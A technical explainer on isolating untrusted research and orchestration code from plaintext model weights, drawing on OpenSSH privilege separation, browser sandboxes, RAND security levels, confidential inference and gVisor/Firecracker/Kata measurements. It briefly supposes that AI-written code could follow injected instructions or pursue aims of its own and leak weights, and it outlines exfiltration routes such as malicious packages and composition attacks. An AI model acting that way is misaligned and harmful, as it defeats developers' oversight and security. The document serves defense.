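# Sandboxing untrusted orchestration code away from plaintext model weights

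## Which code touches the weights, and why it should be less

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. In a frontier language model they take up terabytes, and most of what the developer spent on computing time, data and research went into producing them. Developers encrypt them on disk and on the network, but no accelerator (a GPU or a similar chip) can train or run a large model on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. So the weights have to exist unencrypted, or in plaintext, in the accelerator's memory, often for a while in the host machine's main memory, and sometimes in a file.

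Only a small part of the software that runs around model weights does arithmetic on them or moves them. The rest arranges for the arithmetic to happen. It includes research code, the mostly Python scripts and libraries in which researchers define experiments, and orchestration code, which starts, schedules, connects and monitors jobs. Sandboxing this software away from the weights means splitting the system in two. One process or group of processes, called the weight process, is allowed to hold plaintext weights. All other code stays behind a boundary and can make only a fixed set of calls across it.

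The aim is to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024), points out that a thief who has the weights needs little else: the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power for inference (running the trained model), which then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A boundary is plausible because, as the same report observes, most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, even though people use them all the time.

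### One training step and one request, layer by layer

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists the software that an AI data centre typically runs: Slurm or Kubernetes to allocate machines, PyTorch or TensorFlow as the framework, Megatron Core on top of PyTorch for very large models, and Nvidia's CUDA underneath. A training job goes through these layers from the top down.

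A researcher submits the job to a scheduler, such as Slurm, which picks machines, reserves accelerators and starts a launcher on each machine. The scheduler handles a script, a list of resources and a user name, and doesn't need the weights. The launcher, such as PyTorch's torchrun, starts one Python process per accelerator, tells each process its number in the group, and restarts the group when a process dies. It doesn't need the weights either, but it runs as the same user as the processes it starts, and Linux ordinarily lets a parent process debug its children, which includes reading their memory. A layer that holds no weights may therefore still be able to read them.

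Each Python process then imports its libraries, reads the experiment's configuration and builds the model. At this point Python mostly holds names, shapes and handles. The numbers the handles refer to are in accelerator memory, though they commonly pass through host memory when loaded from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). For every operation in the step, PyTorch chooses a GPU kernel, a function that runs on the accelerator and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel, and passes it the device addresses of its inputs and outputs. The CUDA libraries, loaded into the same process, turn the call into commands in a queue that the GPU reads. The host driver, Nvidia's code inside the operating system, allocates device memory and sets up the tables that determine which process can reach which part of it. The driver therefore controls access to all the weights, although it never needs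 their values.

Only at the bottom does anything calculate with the weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe training data, weights and gradients all sitting in memory that the accelerators read at high speed. The forward pass multiplies the data by the weights and ends in a loss, a number for how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move, and the accelerators average their gradients over the network. Then the optimizer updates the weights, in the simplest case by

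w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) · g(t),

where w is the weights, g the gradient and η the learning rate. Summed over a whole run, this gives w(T) = w(0) − Σ η(t) · g(t). Anyone who knew the starting values, which often come from a random number generator with a recorded seed, and who logged every gradient, could rebuild the final model without ever reading it. Gradients and optimizer state therefore need the same protection as the weights.

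The script that drives a training step typically reads back only a loss, a gradient norm and some timings from the accelerators. By comparison, a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each occupies two terabytes of accelerator memory.

An inference request takes a similar path. A gateway authenticates the user, filters the text and routes it to a server. A tokenizer turns the text into integers, and a serving scheduler groups requests into batches. The framework then launches GPU kernels as before. For each token, the accelerator reads the model's parameters and a cache of intermediate results, and a sampler picks the token from the model's scores. Inference computes no gradients and doesn't change the weights, so the code around them can also change less often.

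| Layer | Plaintext weights in an ordinary job | Needs their values? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, gateway | None | No |
| Launcher | None in its own memory, but it can usually read its children's | No |
| Data loader, tokenizer | Within reach if it shares the Python process | No |
| Research script | Within reach through tensor handles | Only for experiments that inspect or edit weights |
| Framework | Within reach; in host memory at loading and saving | Only for loading and saving |
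| CUDA runtime | In transit during copies | No; it moves bytes |
| Host driver | Controls access to all device memory | No |
| GPU kernels | Read and written directly | Yes |

Confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-protected area closed to the rest of the machine, does not remove the last row. Irregular, a security company that published a whitepaper on the subject with Anthropic, notes that inference there still uses unencrypted weights.

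### Why one process means one set of rights

In the usual PyTorch job, the research script, the main part of the data loader, the logging library and the framework all run in one process. Operating systems enforce protection between processes, but all the code inside one process shares the same address space, open files and devices, and user identity. When a Python script imports a package, the interpreter runs that package's code with all of the process's permissions.

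Code running in the same Python process as the weights can take them without an exploit. A package presented as a progress-bar tool can search the interpreter's list of live objects for tensors, copy them to host memory and write them wherever the job can write. It can also replace the optimizer's update function with one that does the same work and saves a copy of the weights. Python allows both by design, and debuggers and profilers depend on this. Programmers mark a variable as private with a leading underscore, but the interpreter does not enforce that convention. A compiled extension can bypass Python and read memory by address.

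The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a secret to stay secret. For a single-process job, it includes the accelerator and its firmware, the operating system, the host driver, CUDA, the Python interpreter, PyTorch, the research script, and every package they depend on. The number of lines of code depends on the job. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the codebases of leading AI labs at up to billions of lines, but the upper figure is based on an article about Google's company-wide repository, and a training job loads only a small fraction of that. Even that fraction is far more than anyone reviews line by line, and researchers change part of it every day.

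### The attackers

Four kinds of attacker can exploit this arrangement. One holds zero-days, exploits that nobody else knows about. A bug in the parser that reads training images is enough, because the parser runs with the same permissions as the training loop. RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years in OpenSSL, an encryption library that most of the internet relies on, and argued that defenders should expect capable attackers to hold several unreported ones at any time. Finding them is also getting easier. Thiergart (2025) reported in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, and o3 is now several generations old.

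An attacker can also plant a flaw in an upstream dependency. RAND's examples include the backdoor in xz, a compression library, that Andres Freund reported in March 2024, and a malicious change to the JavaScript package event-stream. In a research environment with a few hundred Python dependencies, compromising any one of them would be enough.

An insider needs neither, because editing the research script is part of the job. RAND's interviewees disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

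Some of the code may also have been written by AI. Nevo cited claims by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote as much as 30% of their code, and a much higher figure that a developer at the AI company Anthropic gave for some projects. These self-reported figures count authorship, so a person may still have reviewed the code before merging it. But people don't review code faster just because AI writes it faster, and a change that looks harmless to a tired reviewer gets the same access to the weights as everything else in the process. The model that wrote it may have followed instructions hidden in its input, or may have aims of its own.

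Ordinary sandboxes do not address this. A container or virtual machine protects the host from the guest. Guo and Tomlinson, for example, worry about breakout attacks, in which an attacker escapes from the guest into the underlying machine or a neighbour's memory. Confidential containers do the reverse, and NVIDIA describes them as preventing the host from reading the guest's data and model weights. Both designs treat the guest as a unit, so any code running in it may read anything it holds. If a complete PyTorch job runs in even the strongest virtual machine available, the malicious progress bar can still read the weights, so the boundary has to be inside the job.

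Limiting what the guest can send out is a serious defence, but it doesn't make it safe to let the guest read the weights. A training job has to deliver metrics, logs and checkpoints, and code that can read the weights can hide pieces of them in all of these.

### RAND's levels and the SL5 draft

How much of this matters depends on the attacker one plans for. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of increasing capacity and defined a security level (SL) to match each:

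- SL1 likely thwarts amateurs and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks.
- SL2 likely thwarts most opportunistic efforts by professionals.
- SL3 likely thwarts criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders.
- SL4 likely thwarts most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, of which the top nations can each run more than a hundred a year.
- SL5 could plausibly thwart most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

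The levels are based on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL3 introduces the rule that most directly affects research code. Authorised users work with the weights only through a software interface that makes copying harder, and any code that accesses the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little external code as possible, all of it well established. An ordinary PyTorch job breaks this rule just by importing its usual packages. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

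RAND also wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart co-leads, wants AI labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 it published version 0.1, a preliminary draft, of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and so far it covers only measures with long lead times.

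Their architecture has two zones. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the outside world and supports development, training and internal use of the models. It contains the Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks, each in a single building, that hold every system with direct access to the protected weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) take place in these enclaves. A cap on outgoing bandwidth and accelerator requirements reinforce the isolation.

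Enclaves deny software by default and run only code that has passed testing suited to a nation-state threat and carries a cryptographic signature. Interactive coding environments such as notebooks are prohibited. Every operator binary on the accelerator also needs a signature. Thiergart and colleagues add that signing single operations is not enough, because an attacker who controls the host can chain approved operations to leak data, in what they call a composition attack. The order of operations therefore needs checking as well.

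The draft is deliberately much more permissive outside the enclaves. Its primary use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research, where models write and run experiments faster than any review process could keep up with. The draft lets these experiments run in the outer zone without full human review, in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. This arrangement protects the weights better than it protects the lab's ideas, because the outer zone is full of code and, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out, a few lines of code can convey an algorithmic insight.

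### Sign the research code, or keep it out

The two rules conflict for fine-tuning and interpretability. Both need the weights, so the work belongs inside the enclave. But the scripts that define the runs and probes are research code, which may change ten times in an afternoon and which a model may have written, so the scripts belong outside. For example, a researcher might plan to try forty variants in a day to find out whether some direction in a model's twentieth layer tracks deception.

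If the probe goes into the enclave, each variant must first be tested and signed. The reviewer has to judge whether the code could leak weights, alone or in combination with code already approved, and each accepted script enlarges the trusted computing base. Signing also requires trust in the environment where the code is built, which Anthropic's whitepaper on confidential inference includes among the system components for which it sets design principles. This process suits software that rarely changes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that could be built today with proven technology, but they would serve only finished models, on fixed software with limited connectivity, and research can't be done under those restrictions.

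If the probe stays outside, it sends requests to run certain prompts, project layer twenty onto a given vector, and return forty averages. Nobody needs to review the script, because it never holds any weights. Nevo proposes something like this, vetted access to weights through an API, and Thiergart and colleagues allow API access across the enclave's edge, though version 0.1 does not list the calls. The drawbacks are that someone has to foresee each request and write a trusted implementation of it, each round trip takes time, and every answer carries some information about the weights.

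Much of what a training script does can already be expressed as requests, such as choosing a batch, setting a learning rate, reading a loss, and stopping when the loss rises. A new optimizer or attention kernel cannot, because it performs new arithmetic on the weights themselves. The lab must either sign that code or express the arithmetic in a form that a program inside the boundary can check before the arithmetic runs.

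## Splitting a program by privilege: OpenSSH, Chrome and machine learning stacks

Login servers had a similar problem long before AI labs did. A large program, much of it exposed to the internet, needed a secret for a small part of its work, and a bug anywhere in the program could give an attacker access to everything the program could access. The usual remedy is privilege separation, in which programmers split the program into processes so that the code most exposed to attack has the fewest privileges.

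### OpenSSH: a monitor and a child

OpenSSH is the standard remote-login software on Unix and Linux machines. Its server, sshd, holds the private host key that proves its identity to clients, and it needs superuser rights to check passwords and open terminals. In early versions, the code that parsed network packets ran with those rights too. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split sshd into a monitor, which keeps the privileges, and an unprivileged child, which handles all the network traffic.

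For each connection, the monitor starts the child, which gives up its privileges by switching to a user ID and group ID that nothing else uses and making an empty directory the root of its file system. A single socket connects the child to the monitor. To request a privileged operation, the child sends a message over the socket that starts with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit request type.

The monitor looks up each request's number in a table of permitted requests, and the valid entries change as the login proceeds. At the start, the child may ask only for the public numbers used to agree on a session key and for a signature on that exchange, once each. After the exchange, the only valid request is to look up a user name. Password and public-key checks come next, and a different table applies after login. If the child sends a request that isn't currently valid, the monitor exits.

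The monitor returns as little information as possible to the child. The child sends a hash and receives a signature, but never the host key. It sends a password and gets back whether it was correct, without access to the password database. When the user needs a terminal, the monitor opens the device and passes the child a handle to that terminal only. An attacker who takes over the child can obtain a signature during that connection but can't copy the key.

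The split changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Afterwards, 67.7% of the source lines ran without special privilege, counting the OpenSSL and zlib libraries that sshd uses. For OpenSSH's own code the share was about three quarters. Provos and colleagues therefore estimated that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra rights. This assumes that bugs are spread evenly over the code, which is doubtful, but the real bugs they list are consistent with the estimate. The split would have contained an integer overflow in a function that processed network packets, an off-by-one error in the channel code and a memory error in zlib, which no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. It also contained two bugs that nobody knew about when they built it, one of which would otherwise have given superuser rights to people who hadn't logged in.

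The separation had almost no effect on speed. On a laptop, a 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989, a difference well within the measurement error. Bulk data never passes through the monitor, so the extra messages are few and short.

### The same bug on both sides of the boundary

A flaw disclosed in 2024 shows why the boundary matters. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024), a security company's advisory, describes an error in the timer that disconnects clients who take too long to log in. The timer interrupted sshd and ran functions that are unsafe to call at an arbitrary moment. Because this happened in the privileged, unsandboxed part, an attacker who hit the right moment became superuser without logging in. This took Qualys six to eight hours on average against a current 32-bit Debian system. OpenSSH's developers had fixed the flaw in 2006 and accidentally reintroduced it in 2020.

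While reviewing these findings, the pseudonymous researcher Solar Designer (2024, *CVE-2024-6387*) found a closely related race in the unprivileged child, in versions with Red Hat's patches. He rated its immediate impact lower because code running in the child has fewer rights, and noted that nobody had yet tried to exploit it. Privilege separation limits what an attacker gains from a bug only if the bug is on the unprivileged side, so the size of the privileged part still matters.

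Solar Designer's exchange with Qualys also touches on a less obvious weakness of forking, which creates a child process by copying its parent. The child begins with the parent's memory, so sshd has to erase the private host keys from it. Solar Designer worried for a while that one bug had left keys behind, then found that it affected only the audit log. OpenSSH's developers have since moved towards separate programs. Their long-term aim, according to the announcement *Splitting sshd*, is to put all privileged code in a different binary from the unprivileged code, and release 10.0 moved user authentication into a program with its own address space. Machine learning has the same problem because PyTorch's data loader has traditionally forked its workers on Linux, so a worker forked from a process with weights in host memory starts with a copy of those weights.

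The messages between the processes also need continuing work. In release 10.4, OpenSSH (2026) tightened the validation of state passed between the processes. It also made sshd stop if Linux does not turn on its system-call filter; earlier versions logged the error and continued. The next release limited each host key to one signature when a client asks the server to prove which keys it holds.

### Chrome and Firefox

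Chrome runs a web page's untrusted HTML and JavaScript in a renderer process, which has no direct access to the user's files. A browser process has broader rights and decides which of the renderer's requests to grant. Renderers don't call the graphics driver themselves. They write drawing commands into a buffer, and a separate GPU process checks the commands before using the driver to carry them out. Research code could submit work to an accelerator in much the same way, without opening the device itself.

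Chrome originally allowed pages from different websites to share a renderer. An attacker who took over a renderer through one page could read another site's data from the same memory. Spectre, a class of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, made this worse, because ordinary JavaScript could infer the contents of its own process's memory without any bug in Chrome. Google responded with Site Isolation, which confines each renderer to pages from one site and filters some of the data that other sites would send to it. Site Isolation uses more memory, because each extra process keeps its own copy of much of the browser's working state. Spectre also matters for weights in host memory, since untrusted code that shares a process with them may learn their values without permission to read them.

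Firefox also splits at a finer level, using a framework called RLBox to confine individual libraries, such as a font renderer or a spell checker, to their own region of memory inside a larger process. The C++ compiler treats every value that comes back from the library as tainted, and the program can't use it until a programmer has written a check for it. In a machine learning stack, this could suit a parser that has to stay inside the weight process. It wouldn't contain a Python research script in that process, because the script is the program calling the libraries.

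### What a machine learning stack can copy

Several of these rules apply to weights with little change. The weight process should be small and accept few types of message. It should check each message's arguments and whether the message is allowed at that point in the job. It should share no memory with research code by default. If a design needs shared memory for speed, the weight process has to copy each request before checking it, so that the sender can't change it between the check and the use. The unprivileged process should start as a fresh program rather than as a fork.

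Sshd uses its host key when a connection starts and when the two sides renew their session keys, but a training job uses the weights in nearly every operation, and the results are large. A signature also reveals practically nothing about the key that made it, while the output of a matrix multiplication depends directly on the weights, so a process that held the weights and returned arbitrary intermediate results would soon leak them. The boundary therefore has to enclose the whole calculation, and only the code that prepares it or reports on it can run outside.

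| Part of the job | Can it lose access to the weights? | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizing | Yes | Integers going in |
| Data loading | Yes | Batches of examples going in |
| Batching of user requests | Yes | Request numbers, lengths, free memory |
| Logging and monitoring | Yes | Losses, norms and timings coming out |
| Scheduling and launching | Yes, if it runs as a different user | Start, stop, status |
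| Learning-rate schedule, stopping rule | Yes | A few numbers per step |
| Forward and backward pass, optimizer | No | |
| Averaging gradients | No | |
| Decrypting and encrypting checkpoints | No | |

Each part that moves out of the process holding the weights also needs its own user and its own files, and it must not have permission to debug that process. Sandboxes such as gVisor and microVMs can strengthen that separation.

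### What a crossing costs

Each call across the boundary takes time, and so does each byte. As a share of the original step time, the added time is

added time share = (crossings per step × latency per crossing + bytes crossed / bandwidth) / step time.

Suppose the research script runs outside the weight process and sends it every operator, such as a matrix multiplication or an addition, as a separate call. A training step might need 5,000 of these calls. If each call takes 20 microseconds and the script waits for each reply, the calls add 0.1 seconds, or 5% of a two-second step. A single call to run the whole training step on a batch would add 20 microseconds, or 0.001%.

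PyTorch normally queues GPU work and returns to Python before the GPU has finished. A layer that forwards calls across a boundary can do the same, so Python can send one operator while the GPU is still working on earlier ones. As long as the queue never runs empty, most of the 0.1 seconds overlaps with the computation and adds nothing to the running time. The delay returns when the script needs a value, for example to print the loss or decide what to do next, because the GPU must first finish everything that value depends on. Sending several operators in one message also reduces the delay. At 100 operators per message, 5,000 calls fit in 50 messages, and the latency falls to a millisecond even if the script waits for each one.

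Call latency slows inference more because its steps are much shorter. If generating one token for each sequence in a batch takes 20 milliseconds and needs 2,000 synchronous calls, the same latency per call adds 40 milliseconds and triples the time per token.

Sending text batches across the boundary adds very little time. A batch of 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, at four bytes per token, is about 16 MB. At 10 GB per second, it takes 1.6 milliseconds to transfer, or 0.08% of a two-second training step. A batch of 4,096 uncompressed images of 224 by 224 pixels is about 617 MB, which adds 3% at the same speed. Sending gradients to an optimizer outside the boundary would add far more. If each accelerator sent out 40 GB of gradients and took back 40 GB of updated weights over a link of 50 GB per second, the transfers would add 1.6 seconds to a two-second step. They would also expose the weights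 to the code that the boundary is meant to exclude.

Encryption can lower the bandwidth in the formula. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured language-model inference with the GPU's protected mode on. They found that computation inside the GPU slowed little and that transfers between CPU and GPU were the bottleneck.

Fewer, larger calls are faster, and they are easier to secure because an attacker has fewer operations to chain into a composition attack. But the interface's designers still have to anticipate each kind of call. Compiled computation graphs are meant to avoid this by describing the whole step in one call.

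### Anthropic's split for inference

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) applies this kind of split to a model that serves users. An API server turns each prompt into tokens and handles most of the request logic, and it never receives the weights. An inference server runs the model, but most of its code doesn't receive plaintext weights. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and inputs, passes them to the accelerator, starts the computation and returns encrypted results.

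The rest of the inference server is untrusted and can change often. For that server, the loader acts as a "virtual accelerator" that accepts programs without depending on the model's architecture. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. The loader must also prove its identity. A security chip computes a hash of each stage of the machine's start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the result matches the expected software. An attacker who replaces the loader with a modified version should therefore not get the keys.

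*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, gives more detail on how to keep the trusted part small. The program inside the protected area contains no secrets of its own and works for many models, so it should rarely need to change. It can communicate with the outside only through one predefined tunnel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to start from an empty container image, add only the libraries that loading requires, and audit the ones they can't remove.

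The list of signed programs serves the same purpose as the request table in OpenSSH's monitor. That monitor also restricts the order of requests, and Anthropic's post describes no equivalent. The post's goal is for confidentiality to hold whatever the rest of the system does, as long as the loader runs correctly. Signatures alone can't guarantee this, because of the composition attacks that the SL5 draft describes.

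Anthropic wrote that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing and that methods for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Until that changes, the company relies on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, the software that keeps the virtual machines apart. Anthropic described this work as early research, and the whitepaper covers only inference, not training, fine-tuning or interpretability.

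### Citadel++ and a sandbox for training code

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024) built Citadel++, a system that sandboxes training code, and measured its speed in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*. The sandbox protects the training data rather than the model weights. Citadel++ is meant for cases such as a drug company that wants to train its model on hospital records. The hospital won't hand over the records, and the company won't let anybody inspect its model or its training code. Citadel++ therefore has to run code that could be malicious and that only the company is allowed to read.

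It runs the job in confidential virtual machines. Inside each one, a trusted service starts an unprivileged process for the company's code. Linux namespaces, which give a process its own restricted view of the system, block the code's network access except for a connection to the service. They also prevent it from sharing memory or message queues with other processes. For every training iteration, the service starts a new process with a clean file system and gives it only that iteration's records, so the code can't accumulate records across iterations. To save time, the service keeps a pool of processes already started and warmed up with a dummy model.

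The code can return only gradients, but those could carry records out, so the service adds a random mask to each gradient. The masks from all the hospitals add up to a controlled amount of noise, enough to hide the influence of any single record in the total. This wouldn't protect weights, because they are a single secret that shapes every result. The sandboxed process also loads the whole model, so malicious code running there would already have the weights. An AI lab could reuse the process handling and the isolation, but it would have to reverse the roles, putting the weights in the trusted service and the research code in the sandbox.

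The timings are still useful because they include the time taken to move a model and its gradients across a process boundary. With a batch size of 64, the sandbox made each iteration 44.3% longer for a small three-layer network, 8.8% longer for a six-layer image model and 3.6% longer for a 12-layer language model. Larger models spend more time on arithmetic, so moving data between processes takes up a smaller share. The image model's overhead grew with the batch size, from 8.8% at 64 images to 18.0% at 1,024. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger volume of gradients. Their privacy method, unlike ordinary training, computes a separate gradient for each example.

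These comparisons ran on 12 virtual CPUs without a GPU. In a separate test on the language model, an Nvidia H100 cut the time for the gradient stage by 93.9%. The crossings would take up a larger share of a shorter step, so the 3.6% would probably be higher on a GPU unless the transfers sped up as much as the arithmetic.

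## Sandboxes for the code that runs on the CPU: gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers

Splitting a job into processes, as sshd and Citadel++ do, leaves both sides on one operating system kernel. That kernel enforces the split, so a kernel bug can undo it. A research script that exploits such a bug can become superuser, which normally lets it read the memory of every process on the machine, including the weight process. Such bugs turn up regularly. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a commercial sandbox called Edera, examines seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024. One of them, Dirty Pipe, let an unprivileged user write to memory that the kernel had marked read-only.

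Three widely used sandboxes put another layer between untrusted code and the host's kernel: gVisor from Google, Firecracker from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the open-source Kata Containers.

### Opening a file

Programs can't read a disk themselves. To open a text file, for example, a preprocessing script makes a system call, which switches the processor from the script to the operating system kernel.

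In an ordinary container, usually started by runc, the call goes straight to the host's kernel, which looks up the path in the container's restricted view of the file system, checks the permissions and returns a file descriptor, a number the script uses for later reads. A seccomp filter can block some system calls, but the rest reach the full Linux kernel, and an attacker needs only one exploitable bug anywhere in that code. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, attackers typically open an unusual combination of files or sockets, pass malformed arguments, and race several threads against each other to trigger a kernel bug.

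A bug in runc can also let code escape a container. In CVE-2024-21626 (Leaky Vessels), runc leaked one of its own file descriptors, and an attacker could use it to start a container whose working directory was in the host's file system. The attacker had to influence how the container started, which is easy in a lab where researchers launch their own images.

gVisor intercepts the script's call and passes it to the Sentry, a program that does the work of a Linux kernel but runs as an ordinary process. The Sentry has its own implementation of each call it supports. It finds the file through descriptors that a slightly more privileged companion process, the Gofer, handed over for the container's directories. It then opens the file with a host system call of its own, keeps the real descriptor, and gives the script a number that has meaning only inside the sandbox.

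Until 2023 the Gofer handled every such file operation. gVisor's *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (2023) describes a change that lets the Sentry open files itself, which made a common file query more than twice as fast. The Sentry's filter now has to allow this, so gVisor depends less on that filter and more on Linux's file-system isolation. Operators can switch Directfs off.

An attacker has to take over the Sentry before reaching the host. Google's developers wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents many memory errors. They confine unsafe code to specially named files and allow no C code. An attacker who takes over the Sentry can still make only a short list of host system calls, and so needs a second bug, in one of those calls or in the Gofer. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a Linux kernel flaw that attackers reach by creating namespaces. The Sentry handles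 requests to create namespaces itself, and its filter blocks the corresponding host calls if an attacker takes it over.

Firecracker runs the script in a microVM, a virtual machine with few emulated devices and its own Linux kernel. The script's call to open the file goes to this guest kernel. If the data is already in the guest's memory, the host is not involved. Otherwise the guest kernel queues a request for the disk blocks it needs, and the processor leaves the virtual machine. KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, then passes control to a Firecracker process on the host. Firecracker reads the blocks from a disk image by block number and never receives the script's file path.

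An attacker can take over the guest kernel with an ordinary Linux exploit, but this gives no access to the host. From there, a bug in KVM would give direct access to the host's kernel, while a bug in Firecracker's device code would give access only to the Firecracker process. There is also little device code to attack. AWS launched Firecracker with a virtual network card, a virtual disk and a keyboard with one button for resetting the machine, all written in Rust, which rules out many memory errors. *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the AWS paper, describes one Firecracker process for each microVM, with a wrapper called the jailer around it. The jailer limits what the process can see and use and then drops its privileges, so an attacker who captures the process needs another exploit to reach the host.

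Kata Containers combines the two approaches. According to its documentation, each Kubernetes pod, a group of containers scheduled together, maps to one virtual machine, and each container maps to a process inside it. An agent in the machine starts the containers and mounts their files. Kata can supply those files as a virtual disk, so that opening a file works much as it does in Firecracker. It can also use virtio-fs, where the guest kernel forwards file requests to a server process on the host, which opens the real file. This is more convenient for large datasets, but it gives an attacker who controls the guest another host program to attack.

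Kata's operators also choose the virtual machine monitor, the host program that emulates the devices. QEMU, written in C, supports the most hardware and therefore exposes the most code. Cloud Hypervisor, Dragonball and Firecracker are smaller and written in Rust. Containers in one pod share a guest kernel, so if a lab put the weight process and a research script in the same pod, Kata would isolate them from each other no better than ordinary containers would.

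### Whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor

Researchers who build virtual machines tend to think they isolate code better than gVisor does. Segarra and Penna, who designed the Nanvix operating system with colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere, call hypervisor isolation the gold standard for cloud security and group gVisor with systems whose applications still share a kernel. gVisor's developers answer that a virtual machine also depends on host code. They say that emulating devices in the host's kernel can be more complicated than handling a simple system call, and that many virtual machine monitors run without a sandbox of their own.

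The second objection is weak against Firecracker because of the jailer. The first applies to every system that uses KVM, including gVisor when it uses KVM to intercept calls, so using virtualization hardware doesn't determine which sandbox is safer. That depends on how much host code an attacker can reach after taking over the inner layer, and on whether there is a second barrier beyond it. Firecracker and gVisor are much better than a plain container on both counts, while how Kata compares depends on its configuration.

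A lab can also run gVisor inside an ordinary virtual machine, so that an attacker has to defeat the Sentry, the guest kernel underneath it and the hypervisor. This arrangement suits code that an attacker may have written.

### Start-up time and memory

Published start-up times for the same product differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because people start and stop timing at different points. In 2018, AWS advertised that Firecracker could start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds. Northflank, a hosting company, still repeats that figure, along with two other early figures, less than 5 MiB of memory overhead per microVM and 150 starts a second per host. The 5 MiB covers the monitor but not the guest's kernel or programs, and the 125 milliseconds end when the guest's first program starts, before it has done any useful work.

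*Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from sending a web request to receiving the reply, with no sandbox running beforehand. It tested Firecracker 1.12 and a May 2025 version of gVisor 1,000 times each on a 20-core Intel Xeon server with 32 GiB of memory. *Goldilocks Isolation* timed the complete start of a container on an 8-core Xeon, with the image already on the machine, and averaged five runs. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gave rough figures for comparison with its own tool. All three groups were promoting a rival system.

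| Test | No added sandbox | gVisor | Firecracker | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segarra and colleagues: first web reply, median | 3 ms (plain process) | 161 ms | 1,055 ms; 69 ms from a snapshot | not tested |
| *Goldilocks Isolation*: full container start, mean | 572 ms (Docker) | 684 ms | 2,422 ms | 1,913 ms |
| Wang and Zheng: approximate start | 300 ms (Docker) | 200 ms | 100 ms | not tested |

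gVisor usually started faster than a freshly booted microVM, but its slowest 1% of starts in Segarra's test took 1,186 milliseconds or longer, slightly worse than Firecracker's. A snapshot, a saved copy of a running sandbox, removes most of the wait. gVisor's developers reported in November 2026 that they could restore a 2 GiB sandbox in 939 milliseconds from a slow disk, down from 5,106, and in 71 milliseconds when the host already had the snapshot in memory. This helps Python in particular. As Modal, a cloud company, explained in January 2025, Python finds and loads its libraries through the file system, and a restored sandbox has already done so.

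Segarra and colleagues note that a snapshot is safe to share between customers only if it contains none of their code or data, and that the guest must reseed its random number generator after each restore. A snapshot of a process that holds weights would amount to an unencrypted checkpoint, so a lab should allow snapshots only on the research side of the boundary.

Memory figures are harder to compare. In a replay of bursty cloud traffic, where each request got a new sandbox, Segarra's server used at most 2,211 MiB with Firecracker at 43 requests a second, 382 MiB with Firecracker snapshots at the same rate, and 151 MiB with gVisor at 8.6 requests a second. The server hit contention in the host's kernel long before it ran out of memory. Every published rate is a multiple of 8.62, which suggests that the test raised the load in coarse steps, so the real gap in start rates between gVisor and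 Firecracker may be less than fivefold. Even 8.62 starts a second is about 745,000 a day on one server.

### System calls, files and network

Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine slows plain arithmetic much. In the processor test in *Goldilocks Isolation*, which searched for prime numbers on four threads, Docker, gVisor and Kata ran at speeds within half a percent of each other. Firecracker ran at half the speed, probably because the test's container software didn't properly use the four virtual processors. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, CPU-bound machine learning jobs should also see little slowdown.

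gVisor loses time on system calls. According to a post on gVisor's blog about its use at Ant, the Chinese financial technology company, intercepting a call takes about 800 nanoseconds, against 70 for a native call (gVisor, 2021). By that measure, a script that makes 100,000 calls while importing its libraries loses only 73 milliseconds to interception. Handling each call takes longer than intercepting it, especially for file operations. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took gVisor 216 times as long as an ordinary container, but that figure is out of date because the Gofer no longer handles every such operation.

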